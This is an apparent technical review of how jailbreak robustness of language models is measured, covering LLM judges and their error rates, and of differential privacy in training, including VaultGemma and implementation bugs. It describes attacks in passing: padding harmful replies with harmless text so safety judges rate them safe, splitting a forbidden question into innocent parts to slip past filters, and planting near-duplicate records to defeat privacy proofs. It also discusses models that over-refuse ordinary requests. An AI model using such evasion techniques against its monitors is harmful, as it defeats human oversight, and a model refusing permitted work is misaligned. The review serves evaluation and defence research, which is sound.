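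Because attacks on language models are hard to search for, researchers also lose a useful check. In image research, an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, so a failure shows that the test is faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because automatic attacks can fail even with no limit and no defence. For instance, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues failed in a quarter of scenarios against an undefended GPT-5 Mini.

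### Scoring with a second model

A large test produces more replies than people can read. Early researchers used a program to find stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a successful attack. Most researchers now use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether each reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe three faults in this method.

Many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as harmful. If a model answers a request for a bomb design with a vague chemistry lesson, such a judge records a successful attack even though the attacker has gained nothing.

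Judges are also open to attack, because they read text that the attacker has influenced. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) put harmless text around harmful replies without removing the harmful content. WildGuard, which was the most accurate of the four tested judges under normal conditions, then classified every harmful reply as safe. Judges can fail without an attack, too. When the researchers had the replies rewritten as stories, another judge, from the HarmBench test set, missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, although human readers gave the stories the same labels as the originals.

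Third, a judge can make the same errors as the defence. Suppose a developer builds an output filter from the same model as the judge, and 2,000 of 10,000 replies are harmful. The filter catches 90% of these and lets 200 through. The judge misses the same 200, so the measured attack success rate is zero when the true rate is 2%. Using several judges may not solve this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four judges, found that, for some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but human labellers disagreed with them.

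### How often judges are wrong

Error rates vary widely between judges. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models' safeguards for the research organisation FAR.AI, counted a reply as a success only if it passed three automatic scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for audio-input models, used a more lenient judge. The table compares both judges with the four that Eiras and colleagues tested, using human labels as the standard.

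| Source | Judge | Replies labelled | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | HarmBench | 100 | 12% | 22% |
| Eiras and colleagues | ShieldGemma | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 100 | 4% | 12% |
| Eiras and colleagues | WildGuard | 100 | 2% | 12% |
| *SARSteer* | Language model | 500 | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| Timm and colleagues | Three scores combined | 600 | 23.6% | 2.3% |

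Studies disagree on how reliably language models can judge whether a reply is harmful. In *GuidedBench* (2025), three language models agreed with two human experts on 89% to 97% of 700 replies, while the experts agreed with each other on 93%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges assessed 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, and did little better than the 50% that guessing would achieve.

Sampling probably explains much of this gap. The audit used only replies that another judge had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Its accuracy figures describe difficult cases, so they overstate the error rate across a whole test. But a reported success rate counts flagged replies, and human labellers rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful. Attacks that make many attempts also produce more false alarms. One attack in the audit can try 10,000 variations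 of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

The studies also define "harmful" differently. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted even unworkable instructions as harmful, as long as the model was trying to comply. Timm and colleagues' labellers required specific, usable guidance. Neither study checked whether the instructions worked, which Rando and colleagues note is hard without specialist knowledge.

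### What judge errors do to a reported rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the success rate that a judge will report on average:

*reported rate = true rate × share of real successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless replies flagged*

If a judge misses 10% of real successes and flags 5% of harmless replies, a true success rate of 1% gives a reported rate of 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.85%. Out of 10,000 replies, it correctly flags 90 harmful ones and wrongly flags 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of the reported successes are false alarms.

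A developer who used this judge would struggle to detect an improvement. Reducing the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would lower the reported rate only to about 5.1%, and a perfect defence would still score 5%. At high true rates, the reported rate would be too low, with 90% appearing as 81.5%. The two kinds of error cancel out only when the true rate is one third.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the formula to recover the true rate. Subtracting 5 from 5.85 and dividing by 85 (the 90% caught minus the 5% flagged) gives 1%. This correction requires the judge's error rates, which researchers estimate by having people label a sample. With 200 harmless replies in the sample, the 5% estimate would be uncertain by about three percentage points either way, which is more than the 1% being measured. If the judge really flagged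 4% of harmless replies, a reported 5.85% would mean a true rate of about 2.2%. Lee and colleagues therefore provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. When successes are rare, having people read every flagged reply may be simpler, although this does not find the successes that the judge missed.

Comparing two systems is harder still, because a judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge reports a success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if it catches 90% of successes and flags 30% of harmless replies on the first system, but catches 76% and flags 16% on the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting both results with the same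 error rates can reverse the ranking. Researchers therefore need human labels for replies from every system they compare.

### Why usefulness has to be measured too

A language model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so an evaluator must also measure how much ordinary work a defence prevents. For an image classifier, accuracy on a fixed set of unaltered images is enough to measure this. But people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks, and any test covers only some of them. For example, a test of coding and mathematics would not detect that a defence made the model refuse to answer nurses' questions about overdoses.

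Refusing some requests can also make a model look secure. A model that refused half of all requests at random would halve the success rate of single attempts without being any better at recognising harmful requests. A defence is worth having only if it stops more attacks than random refusal would when both block the same share of legitimate requests.

Measuring how many useful answers a defence blocks raises the same question of what counts as harmful. Timm and colleagues asked specialists to review their test requests, and the specialists partly disagreed about those on chemistry and explosives, where some information also has industrial or educational uses. When a model refuses such a request, reviewers may disagree about whether the defence worked or blocked a useful answer.

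### Systems that change between tests

Replicating a result requires testing the same system. If a company changes its models without announcing it, a failed replication is hard to interpret, because the original result may have been wrong, or the company may have retrained the model or added a filter. Timm and colleagues note that companies block the exact wording of widely shared jailbreaks, although the technique may still work in another form. When an old attack fails, the system can therefore seem more secure even though the company has blocked only one prompt.

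*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests. Closed models also serve as judges, and Schwinn and colleagues warn that these judges may change over time. A tested model could then receive a different score next year even if it had not changed.

Publishing all prompts, replies and scoring code would solve part of this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. But publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. Timm and colleagues removed details from their public report and offer the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers, so most readers cannot check the results. Schwinn and colleagues want academic researchers to concentrate on open models, which would let other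 teams repeat the work, though the results may not apply to commercial systems that have extra filters.

### Is the field really making no progress?

Besides the view that layered safeguards are enough in practice, Rando and colleagues consider three objections to their position.

Some researchers think the field has now turned to real problems. They argue that limits on pixel changes were always a simplification, and that researchers could have invented similar limits for text, such as a fixed jailbreak length, but chose to study realistic attackers instead. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating an attack is useful when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can define it exactly. But they want narrow, formal problems for scientific understanding, and they ask authors to say which purpose a paper serves. The image problem supports their case because researchers can measure how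 far they are from solving it, even though they have not solved it.

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions at the same time. They propose testing each kind of harm separately, because a combined score may penalise a model for reproducing copyrighted text that its developer never tried to block.

Others argue that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images. An image classifier's developer can't block the label "guacamole" outright, because it is wrong for a cat but right for some pictures. A chatbot should not give bomb instructions in any context, so its developer might find the internal activity that precedes harmful replies and block it everywhere. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones, so that no single reply contains anything for a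 filter to catch. They add that similar detectors for adversarial images looked promising until new attacks beat them.

The remaining objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but they doubt that current tests can show how much the worst case has improved. The July 2026 results of Timm and colleagues support both sides. They tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 random and 500 chosen by an expert, and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of requests in one field, such as biology. They found no universal combinations for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5. Newer models were not always harder to attack, as Grok 4.5 resisted the biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3 but did no better in the other four fields.

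The two zeros do not establish worst-case security, because the researchers did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Their judge also missed 23.6% of real successes in the human-labelled sample. If it missed that share on every model, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and would not count as universal. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but they checked the judge's error rates across models and concluded that the errors do not affect how the models compare.

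## What differential privacy guarantees and what it leaves out

Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, is the usual basis for proving a limit on how well any adversary can tell whether a record was in a training set. Such proofs are possible because membership has an exact definition, as a record either was or was not in the set. Nobody can prove that a chatbot will never produce harmful text, partly because "harmful" has no exact definition.

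### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised algorithm, one whose output can vary even when the data stay the same. Training with added random noise is an example, and its output is the trained model. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ in one unit, such as one record. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets and every set E of possible outputs,

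*Pr[A(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in E] + δ*

Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. If δ is zero, one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is also zero, the record has no effect on the output.

The second number, δ, allows for rare exceptions. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a thousand, it would publish about a thousand of them. δ should therefore be tiny. In its main example, *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) sets δ to one divided by the number of records.

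The inequality has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it protects the most unusual record as well as the typical one. This protection also holds against an adversary who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power.

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about someone. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), imagine a differentially private analysis which finds that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can then guess that a particular Joe does too. The analysis would have reached the same result without his data, so the guarantee still holds for him.

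### What ε means for an attacker

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let D contain the record in question and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Let E be the set of outputs that lead the adversary to guess "member". The probability that A(D) falls in E is then the true positive rate, and the probability that A(D′) falls in E is the false positive rate. Substituting them gives

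*true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ*

The definition also limits how much the adversary's certainty can rise. If δ is ignored, seeing the output can multiply the odds that the record is a member by at most e^ε. An adversary who starts at even odds can therefore become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain that the record is a member.

| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
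|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

For ε = 8, multiplying 0.1% by 2,981 gives 298%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. The last figure in the table comes from applying the definition to "non-member" guesses with the two datasets swapped. Under either calculation, a proof with ε = 8 does not rule out an almost perfect membership attack. Such an attack may still not exist, because the true leakage may be far below the bound.

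A guarantee with a large ε can be nearly worthless against membership inference and still protect strongly against other harms, such as the extraction of a long secret. Suppose a record contains a random ten-digit number that appears nowhere else. Someone who has never seen the record has a one in 10 billion chance of guessing the number. At ε = 8, access to the trained model can raise that chance to at most about one in 3.4 million, plus δ.

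This helps explain why experts find it hard to set a maximum for ε. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, but Near and Darais warn that the larger ones do not always give meaningful privacy.

### DP-SGD step by step

Developers usually train a model by stochastic gradient descent, which takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and leave a recognisable effect on the model. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, limits that effect and then adds noise to hide it. Each round of DP-SGD has six steps.

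1. The program samples a batch, including each record with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) is short enough to stay as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one record can now move the sum by at most C.
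4. It adds random noise from a bell curve to every coordinate of the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where the developer chooses σ.
5. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and updates the parameters.
6. It adds the privacy cost of the round to a running total. (In practice, developers usually fix the number of rounds first and choose σ so that the total comes out right.)

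Google used this method for VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it released in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an expected batch size of 517,989 text sequences, a σ of 0.614 and 100,000 rounds. Each sequence is 1,024 tokens long, where a token is a word or word fragment.

On any one parameter, the noise is smaller than the largest contribution a single sequence could make, so an adversary who knew that a sequence was in a certain batch could learn a good deal from that batch's update. Much of the protection comes from the adversary not knowing which batches contained the sequence. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens. If Google packed them all into sequences, there were about 12.7 billion sequences, and each had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch. The proof therefore depends on the program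 sampling batches exactly as the mathematics assumes.

The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss from several analyses is to add their values of ε, so ten analyses at 0.1 each total at most 1. Under this rule, a developer who wanted to stay within ε = 2 over 100,000 rounds would have to limit each round to 0.00002. But more revealing rounds and less revealing ones partly cancel out, so when ε is small for each round, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Programs called privacy accountants compute the total more exactly.

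### What privacy costs in accuracy

Noise and clipping make a model less accurate. Modi and colleagues cite results up to 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best private classifier with ε around 1 labelled 60% of the images correctly, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Classifiers trained without differential privacy exceed 99%.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues estimate that differential privacy sets language models back by roughly five years. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, their privately trained model, VaultGemma, scored 11.2, while Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, scored 39.8. OpenAI's older GPT-2 scored 6.0. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible way to continue a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1, below GPT-2's 47.9.

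Larger batches help because the program adds noise once to the whole sum and then divides by the batch size. In a Google post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would use without differential privacy.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable under the usual assumptions about the adversary. Ertan and van Dijk studied training that makes a single pass through shuffled data in M updates, with an adversary who sees every noisy update. They proved that the noise level σ must be at least 1 / √(2 ln M) to keep the adversary from doing substantially better than guessing. For 100,000 updates the threshold is about 0.21, and any smaller σ forces ε up to about 1 or more. In their experiments, noise at the required level reduced accuracy substantially. They attribute this conflict between privacy and accuracy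 to the assumed adversary, who sees far more than most real ones, and not to DP-SGD itself.

### What a claim has to state

A reader can learn very little about a model from "ε = 2" without also knowing δ, the protected unit, the neighbouring relation, what the adversary can see and which stages of training the proof covers. Google claims that VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence.

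The most important detail is the unit that the guarantee protects, which could be a record, a document or everything that one person contributed. If someone has five records and the guarantee protects each record with ε = 2, the simplest guarantee for the person has ε = 10 and a larger δ. The factor e^ε rises from 7.4 to about 22,000.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual training sequences, not to whole documents or people. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three, and the guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate unit. A document can therefore have much weaker protection than the headline figure suggests, and a person whose details appear on many web pages has weaker protection still.

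Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally supply facts that occur in many. They add that protecting each user, rather than each sequence, would be better wherever a developer can clearly match data to users. Even a single sequence can make a given answer up to 7.4 times as likely at ε = 2. This makes little difference for a long secret, since 7.4 times a negligible probability is still negligible, but it could matter for a yes-or-no question.

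The neighbouring relation specifies how two datasets may differ. Modi and colleagues use the add/remove version, in which one dataset has an extra record. Others use a replacement version, in which one record replaces another. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for add/remove may become 2ε for replacement. For VaultGemma, Google used a third version, "zeroing-out", in which a blank that contributes nothing takes the record's place. Two developers can therefore report the same ε for guarantees of different strength.

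The standard proof for DP-SGD covers an adversary who sees the model after every round. Most real adversaries see only the final parameters, as with VaultGemma, or can only send queries. Modi and colleagues point out that the true leakage may therefore be smaller than the proven bound. Experiments can help determine whether it is, but they can only supply a lower bound on the leakage.

Finally, the claim should name the stages of training that the proof covers. Google applied DP-SGD throughout VaultGemma's pretraining, but this doesn't protect data added later. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page promotes the model for training "custom models that are private by design", but if a hospital fine-tuned it on patient notes, the notes would have no privacy guarantee unless the hospital used DP-SGD for the fine-tuning too.

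### Testing VaultGemma on repeated text

To test for memorisation, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near-copies, but they did detect some in every earlier Gemma model they compared.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that random sampling had missed the text most likely to leak, so they used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly on the first attempt. Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model trained on the same data mixture but without differential privacy, completed 10.9%, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7%. With five attempts per passage,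 VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

This result is consistent with the proof, because if a passage occurs five times, the guarantee for all five copies together is so weak that it permits memorisation. Diwan and colleagues also had no access to Google's training data, so they could not tell how often the passages occurred in it, or whether some occurred at all. Language models can sometimes complete text they have never seen. The comparison with Gemma 2 2B cannot isolate the effect of privacy either, because Gemma 2 2B is larger, and larger models tend to memorise more.

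A developer can reasonably expect VaultGemma not to repeat a passage that occurred once in its training data. But neither the proof nor Google's test gives much reassurance about a passage copied across many websites.

### Is a model private if only its fine-tuning was?

Few developers pretrain with differential privacy. It is less demanding to pretrain on public web data without it and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning on sensitive data. Researchers disagree about whether to call the resulting model private.

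Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues argue that calling a model "private" after private fine-tuning creates a false sense of security, because the word applies only to the fine-tuning data. The web data used for pretraining can contain personal details even after filtering. The model may memorise them before private fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning does not reliably erase them. The danger is greater when the developer publishes the parameters, since anyone can then search the model for memorised text.

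The objection is stronger than it might seem, because data can be public without the consent of the people they describe. Someone else may have posted a person's phone number without asking. The person may later get the page taken down, but a model already trained on it would keep whatever it had memorised.

The case for the practice starts from what the proof does cover. DP-SGD protects the fine-tuning data whatever the model's initial parameters are, as long as those parameters did not depend on the same data. Suppose a company wants to learn from its customers' emails. The emails are secret, while an adversary can often find the web text with a search engine. It makes sense to spend the limited privacy budget on the emails, especially as private pretraining costs so much accuracy. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey written mostly by Google researchers,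 conclude that private fine-tuning of language models produces the best synthetic text when enough original data and computing are available. (Synthetic text imitates a sensitive collection so that others can use it in place of the original.)

Both arguments are sound, but the second supports a narrower claim. The company can truthfully say it fine-tuned the model with differential privacy for each customer or for each email. Calling the whole model private would be misleading, because people in the web data have no such protection. Even the narrower claim fails for an email that was also in the pretraining data, for example because a customer had posted it on a forum.

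### NIST's guidelines

Software vendors sometimes claim that nobody could re-identify a person in data their product has processed. NIST wrote its guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, to help organisations judge such claims. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the final version in March, and NIST said the changes from the 2023 draft made the language more precise.

The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, which Near and colleagues kept in the final version. In the draft, ε and the unit of privacy are at the top. Below them are the correctness of the algorithm, side channels and security. The lowest layer covers access control, whom the organisation trusts and how it collects the data. Each part relies on the ones beneath it. If a thief copies the raw records, the guarantee no longer protects them, however small ε is.

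The draft also lists "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system. One is to assume that any ε gives enough privacy. Another is to compare two guarantees by ε alone when their units or values of δ differ. Near and Darais advise organisations to use existing software libraries where they can, because private algorithms, like cryptography, are easy to get wrong.

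The draft does not set a pass mark. It describes its guidelines as a first step towards standards that would let an outside body certify a system. Until certification exists, a buyer has to check every layer of the pyramid, including those that a proof about training does not cover.

### Why a proof for the model does not cover the system

Side channels are parts of a system that leak information the model alone would not. Debenedetti and colleagues found them both in the filters that clean training data and in the components around the running model.

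A data filter such as deduplication can undermine a proof of differential privacy. Developers remove repeated records because models memorise repeated text far more readily. But whether the filter keeps one record then depends on the others. In the simplest version of an attack that exploits this, the adversary contributes a copy of a target record with the wrong label. If the target was already in the data and the filter deletes both copies, the model never trains on the adversary's copy. The adversary then only has to detect that the copy is missing, which is easier than detecting that a record is present, because models rarely make mistakes on their own training data.

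The approximate version is more powerful. The adversary contributes many records that are each similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate, but not similar enough to count as duplicates of each other. The filter keeps them all if the target is absent, but can delete the whole group if it is present.

DP-SGD's proof covers two training sets that differ in one record. Here the datasets differ only in the target record before filtering, but they may differ in many records afterwards. Suppose the adversary planted eight records and the developer trained with ε = 1. If the filter deletes the whole group, the simplest remaining guarantee has ε = 8, and the limit on the adversary's certainty rises from 73% to 99.97%. Planting more records soon makes the guarantee meaningless.

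Deduplication therefore reduces ordinary memorisation but helps an adversary who can add data and has a particular target. The repeated passages in the VaultGemma test suggest that leaving duplicates in is also harmful. Sampling and packing documents into sequences raises the same problem more subtly. Google defined VaultGemma's privacy unit after this step, so removing one document beforehand could shift the boundaries of many sequences, and the stated guarantee does not bound the effect.

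Output filters break the proof in a different way. A private model stays private whatever anyone does to its answers, provided that they do not consult the training data again. The copying filter described earlier does consult the data, which is how it reveals membership. Take a passage that occurs in one record, and suppose that a user gets the model to output it. If the record is in the training data, the system blocks the answer with probability 1. If it is not, the probability is 0. The definition then requires

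*1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ*

No value of ε satisfies this unless δ is 1, and setting δ to 1 guarantees nothing. The privacy proof for the model is still correct, but it doesn't cover the whole system that users interact with.

Programs that prepare inputs can leak as well. A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a language model reads, and developers usually build its vocabulary from statistics of a large text collection. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an adversary can use this vocabulary to learn rare words in the training data. Google built VaultGemma's tokenizer without differential privacy and also used it for other models. The guarantee therefore does not cover the tokenizer, although this does not prove that the tokenizer leaks anything sensitive.

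In principle, a developer could repair the proof by defining neighbouring datasets on the raw data and including every component that reads that data. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend this end-to-end analysis but warn that interactions between the components make it difficult. The repaired proof would still cover only the training data. Some systems compare queries from different users to detect attacks, and an adversary can find out what others have asked by sending carefully chosen queries. Private training cannot prevent this, because the other users' queries were never in the training set.

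## When the running code does not match the proof

A privacy proof can hold for a model but not for the filters and tokenizer around it. It may not hold for the model either, because the proof describes an algorithm and the developer runs a program that can differ from it. The program may choose its batches differently, divide by a number that depends on private data, round its results, or contain an ordinary bug. The developer may also compress the model after testing it. Some of these differences are harmless in practice, but others leave almost no guarantee.

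### Shuffled batches

The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes that the program samples each record independently in every round (Poisson sampling). Most programs instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size and work through them in order. Developers often still report the ε that Poisson sampling would have given.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) traces this habit to the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD, which said that batches are shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier. Developers have practical reasons to shuffle. Independent (Poisson) sampling produces batches of varying size, but some hardware, including Google's chips, needs every batch to have the same shape. Picking records at random is also slow when the dataset does not fit in memory.

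Shuffling gives an adversary two advantages over Poisson sampling. First, every record is certain to be used. If training makes one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, a shuffled record enters exactly one batch, whereas a record sampled for each batch at a rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of never entering any. Second, the other records can help the adversary locate the target. If a batch must hold 100 records and the adversary can tell that it holds 100 others, the target cannot be in it. Poisson sampling prevents this because it selects each record independently.

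For 10,000 rounds with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues calculated that Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96. Shuffling gives an ε above 10.994, almost the same as the 10.997 for batches taken in a fixed order. For an adversary who starts at even odds, this raises the limit on certainty from 88% to 99.998%. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling, which is still a difference of more than a factor of eight.

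These figures describe the worst case, in which the adversary sees every noisy sum and the records are those that reveal the most. Shuffling is not always worse, since for large enough ε the shuffled version satisfies the definition with a smaller δ than the Poisson version. But a developer cannot assume that the Poisson figure is a cautious estimate for shuffled training.

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) checked whether the gap appears in real training. They trained models many times with and without a target record, attacked the trained models, and converted the attack's error rates into a lower bound on ε. Using settings from leading private models, they measured an ε up to four times the claimed value. Batch size made a large difference. For a small classifier of clothing images with a claimed ε of 1.0, the measured value was 3.46 with batches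 of 100 records but 0.96 with batches of 1,000, which is within the claim.

Some programs shuffle less thoroughly, either shuffling only part of the data at a time or forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. Annamalai and colleagues found such shortcuts in 2.6% of public repositories for non-private training, whose code developers often adapt for private training. When the claimed ε was 0.1, the actual ε was at least 0.29 with the first shortcut and at least 1.00 with the second. The researchers acknowledge that the gaps often appear only with small batches and strong adversaries, but the guarantee is supposed to cover those cases too.

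The obvious remedy is to sample as the proof requires. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with batches of a fixed shape. The program draws a Poisson batch and fills the empty places with dummy records of zero weight. If the batch is too big, the program drops some records at random, and a small correction to the proof accounts for this. The paper also extends the earlier calculation to training that passes through the data several times. With the same noise, shuffled and Poisson training produced about equally useful models. Shuffled training takes less computing, but with correct accounting it needs more noise to reach a small ε, and its models were then worse.

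### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

After adding noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, DP-SGD usually divides the result by the expected batch size. This step has no effect on privacy if the divisor is a fixed number that the developer chooses without looking at the data. If the program always divides by 500, for example, anyone who sees the result can multiply it by 500 and recover the noisy sum.

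Many programs divide the noisy sum by the number of records, N, times the sampling rate, q. Under the add/remove relation, the neighbouring dataset has N + 1 records, so the divisor changes too. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, preprint) argues that the usual proof does not cover this, because it bounds what the noisy sum reveals, but the program releases that sum divided by a number that depends on who is in the dataset.

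The information leaks through the width of the noise. For example, if a dataset of four records and a neighbour with five are both sampled at a rate of 0.5, the divisors are 2 and 2.5, so the noise in the second result is 20% narrower. An adversary could learn little about this width from a single noisy value, but an update contains a separate noisy value for every parameter. An adversary can use n such values to estimate the width to within about one part in √(2n). For a model with 26,010 parameters, that is one part in 228, so a 20% difference is unmistakable.

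Adding more noise does not solve this, because the width shrinks by the same proportion whatever σ is. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee they can derive approaches zero as the number of parameters grows, while the usual proof gives the same guarantee for a model of any size. In most settings, their result is a warning rather than proof that the usual guarantee fails, because it assumes an adversary who also learns which records were in each batch. When every record enters every batch (q = 1), their analysis is exact, and the leakage does exceed the usual guarantee if the model is large enough.

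The larger the dataset, the less one extra record changes N and therefore the width of the noise. With 60,000 records, the width changes by one part in 60,000, but an adversary can measure it only to about one part in 1,700, even with a model of 1,485,217 parameters. By a rough calculation, an adversary who could separate the noise from the gradients would guess correctly whether the extra record was present about 50.6% of the time after one round. With σ = 10 and a sampling rate of 0.005, the usual guarantee would allow 50.01%. The excess is large relative to what the guarantee allows but tiny in absolute terms, although it builds up over many rounds.

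Opacus, Meta's library for private training, has a more awkward version of the problem. From version 1.0 to at least version 1.5.4, it has by default divided by the number of records times the sampling rate, rounded down to a whole number. Most neighbouring datasets then have the same divisor, and the usual proof holds. But with a sampling rate of 0.005, the divisor rises by one at every 200th record. It is 700 for 140,199 records and 701 for 140,200. That change of one part in 701 is quite clearly detectable in a model with 1,485,217 parameters, even in a single round. Few pairs of datasets are affected, but the privacy guarantee has to cover every pair.

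Wang and colleagues also audited four published methods for private training: DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage. They ran one training step 10,000 times on datasets of four and five images, and tried to tell from each update which dataset the program had used. All four methods leaked more than the usual proof allows. This is good evidence that the effect exists but weak evidence about its size in practice, because useful models are trained for many steps on far more images. Larger audits would have taken too much computation. For three of the methods, the researchers replaced the version of Opacus in the public code with one that matched the published description, so those results do not apply exactly to the code that others have downloaded. In a separate test of DP-FETA with the newer version of Opacus, they again found excess leakage, on datasets of three and four images.

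One reply from defenders of current practice is that the divisor is harmless if the developer fixes it in advance. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues leave it out of their analysis for this reason, noting that it can be absorbed into the learning rate (the public setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters). Wang and colleagues agree about fixed divisors but object that the audited programs do not use one.

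Another reply is to define neighbouring datasets as having the same size, N, as the replacement and "zeroing-out" relations do. N can then be public. But a developer who reports an add/remove guarantee would have to change the claim to use this reply.

The divisor in Opacus may put large datasets at risk as well as small ones. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) flagged it as a violation but noted that the privacy loss falls as the dataset grows. Earlier tests measured an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset, where the library's accountant gave about 1.2, and found no such gap on large datasets. However, those tests used updates with few values, where the effect is weakest.

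The dispute does not show that private training on large datasets is generally unsafe, but developers have no good reason to wait for it to be settled, because the fix is easy. They can divide the sum by a constant or, in Opacus, choose the setting that leaves it undivided. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries ask the user to state the dataset's size as a public fact, or release the size with noise and count that release against the privacy budget. Opacus had still not patched the problem at the time of their audit, more than two years after someone reported it.

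### Bugs in privacy libraries

Most developers take private algorithms from a library, as NIST advises, rather than write their own. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations, but their summary table marks 12 errors, spread over eight of the libraries. One of these errors made the library overestimate its leakage, which reduces accuracy unnecessarily but does not expose anyone's data.

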